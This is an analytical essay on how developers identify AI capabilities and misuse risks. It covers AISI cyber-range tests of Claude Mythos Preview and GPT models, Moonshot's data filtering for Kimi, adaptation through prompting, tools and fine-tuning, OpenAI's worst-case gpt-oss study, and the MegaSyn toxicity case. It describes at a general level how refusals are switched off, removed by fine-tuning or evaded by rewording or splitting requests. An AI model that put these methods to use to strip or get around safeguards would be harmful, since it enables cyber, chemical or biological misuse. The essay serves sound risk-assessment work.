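A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as refusing a dangerous request. An affordance is something a model's setting lets it do, such as running commands or reaching the internet. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary EU guide to complying with the AI Act, lists all three as sources of systemic risk.

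Suppose a model has the skill to break into a badly protected office network. If it refuses every request to do so, it has the capability without the propensity. If it runs in a chat window with no connection to other computers, it lacks the affordance and can only give advice. An attacker may be able to get around both limits by rewording the request until the model complies and connecting the model to software that can reach the network. Developers concerned about deliberate misuse therefore most need to know about the capability, and evaluators often switch off a model's refusals before testing for it.

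A model that fails to complete a simulated attack may lack the skill, but it may also have declined to try or lacked a tool it needed. A success is easier to interpret because it shows that the capability exists in at least one setting.

### Where unlisted skills come from

Pre-training data includes computer programs, reports of bugs in them, and programmers' fixes. A model can predict the text of a fix better if it represents what the bug was and what it would have let an attacker do. Training therefore strengthens this knowledge, even though the developer never asked for it.

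Reinforcement learning also teaches a model methods for solving problems. If a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model learns to guess what is wrong, try a change, read the error message and try again. People look for ways into a computer system using the same method. The developer may have specified only that the model should write correct code, but a model that fully meets that specification can also be good at finding flaws in other people's code.

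Developers cannot predict all such skills by searching the training data. A search would find obvious sources, such as hacking manuals, but a skill can also come from a combination of ordinary documents, and no one has a reliable way to work out which combinations, among trillions of words, a network will learn to use.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described why it is hard to forecast what a model will be able to do. Pre-training loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, parameters and computing power, but particular skills can improve abruptly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the version with 175 billion got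 80%. Developers could not have predicted from the loss curve where that jump would come. Ganguli and colleagues added that people can type anything into such a model, so a capability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it.

In the same year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

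Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps result from how researchers score answers. An answer to an addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets an *n*-digit answer right with probability *pⁿ*. Steady improvement on single digits can then look like a sudden jump in accuracy on whole answers. The same arithmetic applies to any task that requires many steps in a row.

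| Success on each step | Five steps in a row | 32 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt. They argued that much of the evidence for sudden gains in ability was weak, but did not claim that such gains can never happen.

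Their reply gives developers a useful method, which is to score partial progress on a dangerous task. Developers who do this have a better chance of anticipating the skill than those who wait for the first complete success. But an attacker usually gains little from a break-in that fails at the last step, so the score that counts only complete successes, and rises abruptly, is often the one that matters for harm. In the last column of the table, a model that improves from 90% to 98% on each step goes from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, so nobody can use a table like this one to determine the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

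Schaeffer and colleagues worked with abilities for which somebody had already written a test. Developers can't give partial credit or draw a smooth curve for a skill that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore weakens the claim that capabilities are unpredictable, but it has much less bearing on whether developers know which capabilities to look for.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected technology and security companies. The company was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's technical post from the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), describes the model as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable at computer security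 tasks".

An attacker has to find a flaw in a piece of software and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, report that the model was far better at developing exploits than earlier frontier models. They were most worried by its ability to carry an attack from a flaw to a complete break-in.

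Accounts differ on where this skill came from. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks and that its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, the hacking skill that led Anthropic to hold back the model's general release is a clear case of an unlisted capability.

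A rival hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattack tasks through reinforcement learning. This is only an inference from the published results, but it is plausible. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, so a computer can assign rewards automatically. Free software offers almost unlimited practice targets. Anthropic already tested its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, and it could have turned those tests into training tasks. The results also fit the hypothesis, since a larger pre-training run tends to improve a model a little at everything, whereas Mythos Preview gained most in hacking and software engineering.

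That pattern doesn't settle the matter, because hacking draws heavily on software engineering, and a model that has improved sharply at one might well improve sharply at the other. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the size of the improvement but not its cause. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them concerned with developing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Extending the trend would have predicted a model this good in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

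Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on using them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

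Older models may already have had some of the capability behind the apparent leap, but nobody had paid for a search large enough to reveal it. A developer's release-day list of what its model can do may therefore include only what someone has so far had the budget to observe.

If Anthropic did train Mythos Preview on cyberattacks, the first premise largely fails for this model. The company would have chosen the skill, and anyone who saw the list of training tasks could have predicted it, though perhaps not its strength. Such a list would then be one of the most useful documents for identifying risks, and could reveal some that a compute threshold would miss. Other companies could also reproduce the skill fairly soon, because they would mainly need suitable practice tasks.

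If the skill was a by-product, Anthropic had less warning, but later developers have more. They now know from Mythos Preview that training a model to write better code is likely to make it better at attacking code too, and they can plan for that. The by-product account is still troubling for skills that no earlier model has shown, because developers have no example to tell them that general improvement will bring those skills.

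### Results from the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to measure hacking skill under controlled conditions. Its hardest tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. The institute tested Mythos Preview on two ranges in the spring of 2026 and three OpenAI models on a harder one in the autumn.

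| Results published | Model | Range | Complete break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
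| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average rose by about 38%, while the share of attempts that ended in a complete break-in rose from zero to three in ten. This is the effect Schaeffer and colleagues described, in which the same improvement looks gradual or sudden depending on how it is measured.

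The institute told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It also found that the model was still improving when it reached the spending limit for each run, so a higher limit would probably have raised the score. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

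A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed both ranges. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, described the model as appearing to have gained capabilities since its launch. Epoch AI instead identifies the stronger version as the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April, which implies that the institute's first results described a weaker model than the one already in use. Even a careful test result can be out of date on the day it is published if the developer has kept training the model.

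The skill soon appeared outside Anthropic's models, when GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to a single model family. The result fits either account of Mythos Preview's training, since two companies could have made the same general improvements or trained their models on the same practice tasks.

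The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, where, unlike in the two earlier ranges, it planted no weak route for models to find. According to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review and threat modelling, in which a team works through a design looking for ways an attacker could get in. Both Astra models still found a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

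These results depend on conditions that the scores don't show. The AI Security Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect public use. In the terms above, the institute measured capability without the usual propensity to refuse. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. Automated protection was running, but no security staff watched the network or responded. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked some recent software updates. The institute also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

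A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that the institute had intended them to work their way towards, although they still had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute now treats the test as starting from a network that an attacker has already partly entered. This weakens the result as a measure of breaking in from outside. The mistake is also a small example of incomplete identification, because experts designed and reviewed the network without noticing the opening.

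Other limits suggest that the models may be more capable than the results show. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The Astra models carried out original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which the institute had never seen on its earlier ranges. Those ranges could not have revealed this behaviour if a model only needed to find the route that the institute had planted.

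Cyberattacks were already a known danger. The institute had been testing models for hacking skill for three years before Mythos Preview, and every serious list of AI risks included cyberattacks. People were surprised by how soon the skill reached a given level and by the methods the models then came up with. For cyberattacks, the first premise therefore holds much better for the details of a capability than for its general category. This is still a practical problem, because a developer that lists "may assist cyberattacks" has identified a risk, but it will choose very different safeguards for a model that explains old flaws than for one that can get into a reviewed network for $168.

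### Removing the data: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer might hope to rule out a skill by removing the training data it comes from. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights and, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), did not want such a release to extend the frontier of cyber capability.

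The launch post on Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more training after pre-training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot saw hacking skill rise steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and the final training) and to a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in.

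The comparison used an internal test in which a model must develop working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. The version that kept the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the older Kimi K3 scored 33%.

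The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 only from 57.5 percentage points to 48, leaving about five-sixths of it. That fraction is only a rough guide, because percentage points near the top of a scale are hard to compare with those lower down, and three attempts per task can hide differences between strong models. No outside group has repeated the comparison on Moonshot's internal test.

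The experiment also bears on the dispute over Mythos Preview. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained Kimi to hack and that the skill came with broad coding data. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks Moonshot found in its own reinforcement learning, which suggest that a company can train a skill directly without setting out to build a hacking model. But most of the gain remained without those tasks, which supports the view that general training can produce much of the skill. Neither point shows what happened at Anthropic, which used different data and methods.

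Moonshot did not test a model that had never seen any security material. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and removing security material from later training could not erase what K3 had learned. The filter may also have missed relevant documents. A company that filtered its data from the start of pre-training might get a larger reduction. Filtering may also work better for knowledge that appears in few places than for a skill so close to ordinary programming.

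For this model, at least, removing material from the training data did not set a fixed limit on what it could do. Moonshot knew what it had removed, but it had to run the test to learn what the model could still do. To bring the score down to K3's level, it might have had to give up some of the general coding tasks as well, and writing code is one of the main things customers want from the model.

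## How adaptation changes what a model can do

Moonshot's test score of 81% applies only to Kimi K3.1 Pro as the company released it. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the kind of security material that Moonshot removed, or connect it to hacking software. The argument's second premise is that such adaptations, made after a developer has tested a model, change what the model can do. Most forms of adaptation cost far less than training a new model.

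### Forms of adaptation

The simplest form of adaptation is prompting, which changes only the text the model receives, not its weights. A user can show the model a few solved examples before asking a question, or tell it to work step by step. Working in steps helps because a language model generates its answer one token at a time, based on the text so far, so it can build on its own intermediate results.

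Further training on a narrow dataset changes a model's weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that trained the language model PaLM on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation that ordinary data cleaning removes. After this training, a version with 8 billion parameters beat the original version with 540 billion on two difficult sets of problems.

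Tools can help a model with tasks that it does badly on its own. The model writes a command, such as a sum for a calculator, and ordinary software runs it and inserts the result into the text. Researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Tools can also let a model do tasks that it could not do with text alone. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting agent could plan and run chemistry experiments from a single instruction.

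Scaffolding organises the model's work. In a scaffold called LATS, the model proposes several next steps, tries them out, judges the results and returns to the most promising one. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with basic prompting, but it used roughly 80 times as much computing per problem.

Using more computing time per answer can improve a model's results even without an elaborate scaffold. The model can reason for longer, or it can produce many answers and a program can pick the best. A version of the programming model AlphaCode with 300 million parameters and a million attempts at each problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. Producing many answers works best when they are easy to check. An attacker can quickly see whether an exploit works, whereas checking a biological protocol may take weeks in a laboratory.

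People can also combine models, so one model's performance can improve because somebody released another. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, to use on 3,900 questions about what characters know and believe. The best scaffold greatly improved its accuracy, while scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself achieved only part of that gain. The strongest scaffolds exploited regularities in the questions, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

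### Who can adapt a model

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and alter a copy.

| Form of adaptation | Closed model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Any user, though the provider can log and filter requests | Anyone who can run a copy |
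| Further training | The provider, and customers if it sells a training service | Anyone with the data, skill and hardware |
| Tools and scaffolding | Any customer who can connect software to the model | Anyone who can run a copy |
| More computing per answer | Customers, within the provider's limits | Anyone who can pay for the hardware |
| Combination with other models | Customers, though each provider sees only its own part | Anyone, including by merging the weights of two models |

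The provider of a closed model can suspend an account or withdraw a feature when it notices a dangerous adaptation. This control is imperfect because customers can use some training services to override a closed model's safeguards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly.

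Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user of public weights by their resources. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can do modest further training on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a model fully, and a few actors have resources comparable to the original developer's. The largest open models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and train, which keeps many people from adapting them directly. However, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download, and the original developer can't recall either version.

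### Measuring the gain

It is hard to compare adaptations that improve different skills, because five extra points on a mathematics test may represent more progress than five on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much additional training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose that a model trained with compute *C* improves its score after an adaptation, and that an unadapted model would need compute *C′* to reach the improved score. Then:

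compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

In one example, researchers trained a verifier, a model that grades another model's solutions to mathematics problems, to check every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points. A model pre-trained with 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points higher, 72% against 52%. If the score rises by the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to roughly eight times the pre-training compute (200 raised to the power 8/20). Training the verifier took about 0.001% of the compute used for pre-training.

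Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Further training, as share of original compute | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| LATS scaffold | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
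| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and further training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Under EU law, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so none of the adaptations in the table would make a company the provider.

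The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers who publish a new technique may choose tests on which it does well. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps with a particular task. For the model trained on scientific papers, one extrapolation produced a gain of 1.2 million, which suggests that the assumed relationship between compute and scores had broken down. Multiplying the gains from several techniques would probably overstate their combined effect, because Davidson and colleagues suspect that each one adds less when others are already in use. The survey is stronger evidence that cheap adaptations can matter a great deal than it is for the size of any particular gain.

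In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model that spends more time reasoning before it answers. On three tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute. Customers could not have made this change to GPT-4o's weights themselves, but it shows how much a developer can improve a model without a larger pre-training run.

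*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the benefit of using more computing per answer varied widely between tests, although repeated submissions improved results on all five main tests. Recent models also made better use of the extra computing than earlier ones, so a developer can't assume that the gain measured on last year's model will be the same for the next.

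It is also hard to tell why a scaffold helps. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on a coding agent exploring unfamiliar puzzle environments. In one set of puzzles, the scaffolds with higher average scores also cost more to run. The improvement may have come from the scaffold's design, the additional computing or both. Success may also have raised the cost, since an agent that gets further has more opportunity to use computing. The cause matters little to an attacker who only wants a result, but it matters for forecasting because a developer can estimate how fast computing will become cheaper more easily than it can predict the next good idea for a scaffold.

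### Why a test result is a lower bound

A test score describes one configuration of weights, prompts, tools and computing limits. It also depends on elicitation, the effort testers made to bring out the most the model can do. The model's full capability on a task is the highest score it could reach with any adaptation that somebody could apply. Testers try only some adaptations, so the best score they observe is a lower bound. People also invent new adaptations after the test, which can raise the maximum while the weights stay the same.

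This reasoning applies to the task in the test, but a high score can still overstate the real-world danger. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, and a mistake in setting up the test can help the model, as happened with Zero Energy.

Testers can't find a model's maximum performance just by increasing the computing budget until the score stops rising. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the score may rise again with a larger budget or a different scaffold. Testing a model without a scaffold can also underestimate what it can do with one. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to do unaided what other models did with a scaffold. The unaided models did worse than scaffolded models of the same size, although larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the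 gap. The researchers argue that this is because a scaffold can carry out a search too complex for a model to reproduce in a short chain of reasoning. Their proof depends on an unproved assumption about the limits of computation.

Testers can get closer to the maximum by imitating an attacker, including by altering the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend this whenever a developer plans to publish a frontier model's weights, and say it gives a tighter upper bound on what people could extract. But the result is an upper bound only if the testers are at least as capable as everyone who will later try and have access to the same tools; otherwise it is a better lower bound.

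### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

A 2022 commentary by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins describes how easily people can repurpose a model. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company to discuss how others might misuse such technology. Ekins reproduces part of the commentary in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

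The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and uses predictions of their effects to guide its search. It normally rewards a molecule for acting on the intended target in the body and penalises it for predicted toxicity. Urbina and co-authors changed the scoring so that the software rewarded toxicity too, and directed the search towards molecules resembling a known chemical weapon. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

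A model that can recognise toxic molecules to avoid them can also help someone find them. The adaptation needed little computing power or programming. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team used open-source data and a 2015 Mac.

The MegaSyn researchers had spent decades using computers to improve human health, but wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". A HAZOP team might have spotted it, because MegaSyn was supposed to penalise toxicity and applying the guide word "reverse" to that intent leads directly to rewarding toxicity. The case therefore shows that experts can overlook an obvious danger, but not that the danger was impossible to identify. A general-purpose model would be harder to examine this way because it has no single scoring rule that a team could imagine reversing.

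Nobody made or tested the molecules, and the team chose not to narrow the list by computer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, concludes that the demonstration showed how easily the model could be redirected but did not establish that the proposed molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory could fail in practice. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2026), specialised equipment, regulated materials and practical skill still limit chemical misuse, but general-purpose models are gradually weakening these barriers.

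### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss. Before the release, it tried to estimate how dangerous they could become by adapting the larger one itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

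The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it in two fields. For biology, they trained it with a web browser and a collection of specialist material. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and had it practise on 264 hacking challenges.

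Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what a release would add to the models people could already download. They also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level, which for biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

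On OpenAI's own biology tests, the adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

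The adaptation made little difference to hacking skill. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four percentage points. No model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as managing time and using tools, that OpenAI had already trained extensively. Adaptation may therefore add less when a model's developer has already done most of the same work.

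The test has several gaps. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were basic, and the hacking challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team did not try combining gpt-oss with other models or restoring the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. They had expected a separate reduction in biology data to weaken gpt-oss relative to o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability, but found no clear effect. Later tools could change the result, since an attacker can now ask a much stronger model to design a scaffold for gpt-oss.

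Wallace and colleagues did not adapt the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much capability gpt-oss added beyond those models. This strengthens their conclusion about the release's marginal effect, but it doesn't help establish how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

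### Leaving a safety margin

The small gains in the hacking tests support an objection to the second premise. If adaptation usually improves a model by a limited, measurable amount, a developer could forecast the improvement and act before the model reaches a dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues recommend leaving a safety buffer for such improvements. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and met a capability threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

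A 10% pass mark may leave little safety margin on a long task. If an attack has 32 independent and equally difficult steps, a model that completes it 10% of the time succeeds at about 93% of individual steps. To complete it half the time, the model would need to succeed at about 98%. A scaffold that raised the success rate on each step by five percentage points would therefore be enough to take the model from 10% to about half. Developers can reduce this problem by also measuring progress on individual steps, as Schaeffer and colleagues' work on partial credit suggests.

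Forecasts also depend on which techniques people already know about. The examples that Davidson and colleagues analysed in 2023 did not include using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length before answering, which Epoch AI later estimated to be equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. A developer could choose a larger margin to allow for surprises, but it would then restrict some models that never become dangerous, and it would still have no firm basis for choosing the size of the margin.

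Forecasting is easier for a closed model that is tested regularly, because the safety margin has to last only until the next test. The provider can also monitor how customers adapt the model and restrict access. A developer that publishes the weights needs a margin that will last for as long as people keep copies. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

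Even a generous margin applies only to capabilities the developer already measures, so it can't cover a new kind of task that becomes possible when someone connects the model to new equipment. Margins are therefore more useful for judging the size of a known risk than for finding new risks.

AI companies have made few written commitments to account for improvements made to a model after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. One criterion was whether a framework explained how the company accounts for these improvements, either in its testing methods or through a justified safety margin. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI scored 25%, NVIDIA scored 10%, and the other six scored zero. Microsoft commits to reassessing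 its models at least every six months to account for better training and tools, but on a separate criterion, how often companies promise to repeat their tests, seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

These scores involve judgement and cover only the companies' written commitments. OpenAI, for example, scored only 25% on later improvements even though it had already carried out the gpt-oss study. The assessment also used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

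## How misuse routes multiply when the same skills serve good and bad ends

The argument's third premise is that the routes to misuse multiply. Even if a developer knew everything its model could do and could stop anyone from changing it, the developer would still have to work out how people might use the model to cause harm.

### The parts of a route

A misuse route is a sequence of steps by which a particular actor, with particular resources, uses a model to cause harm. A full description includes the actor, their goal, the capabilities and tools involved, and the steps they have to carry out without AI.

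A criminal gang seeking a ransom from a hospital could use a model that can write persuasive emails, translate and program, connected to an email account and a command line. The gang would still have to collect and launder the money itself. An intelligence service could use the same capabilities and tools to copy patient records. That is a separate route because different safeguards apply to it. A bank might notice the gang's ransom payment, for example, but copying records for espionage involves no ransom payment to notice.

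Now suppose a team lists 20 capabilities and considers only routes that use three of them. The number of possible combinations is:

(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

If five kinds of actor could each use any combination with any of six sets of tools, the number of routes is:

1,140 × 5 × 6 = 34,200

The grid for the syringe pump had 35 cells. A specialist who spent ten minutes on each of the 34,200 routes would need about three years of full-time work. The number of routes also leaves out the actors' goals and the steps they take without AI.

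The inputs are illustrative, but they show how the first two premises add to the third. If testers discover a 21st capability, it can be combined with any pair of the other 20, which adds 190 combinations and 5,700 routes. Adding a seventh set of tools instead would also add 5,700 routes.

One reply is that most of these routes are harmless or redundant. Skill at chess, poetry or cooking poses no threat, whatever tools the model has, and two routes that differ only in the email program need the same defence. A team can therefore set aside whole groups without examining each route. If it could set aside 99% of the routes this way, a manageable 342 would remain.

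But the team has to recognise which groups are harmless, and that depends on what its members can imagine. The MegaSyn researchers, for example, had overlooked a dangerous use of their own software. The reply does show that the raw total is a poor measure of danger. The total better reflects how much sorting somebody has to do and how often they have to repeat it.

### Rebuilding the source code of games

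An unplanned use can also spread quickly without any new kind of capability. Programmers write software in source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine code that computers run. Companies usually sell only the machine code. Hobbyists have long worked backwards from it to recreate the source code of old video games, a practice called decompilation. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of their reasons: archivists want to preserve code that might disappear, players look for glitches that let them finish faster, and others want to run a game on a new machine.

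Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that hosted their tools and tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Its administrator wrote that recent models could greatly speed up decompilation if people guided them and reviewed the code. But some newcomers had used AI to finish volunteers' projects and release the results as their own versions, which the administrator called "hostile forks".

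TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives three reasons for the sudden progress. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games, so AI often completed only the last part. The software tools had also matured. Finally, the work suits AI agents because a computer can check it. An agent writes source code, compiles it, and compares the result with the original game byte by byte, and it can repeat this for hours without a person checking the results. One developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 *Call of Duty* game. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of its functions, the small units that make up a program, matched the original exactly.

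The models' developers had trained them to write and correct code, and decompilation required few other skills. Whether decompilation counts as misuse depends on the user's goal. The same rebuilt code can preserve a game that its publisher has abandoned or help someone sell a copy of it. Koebler reports that mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs, which fall in a grey area of copyright law, appeared in the same weeks, and that small game studios complain that people use AI to copy their work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters ran a system that decompiled 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys.

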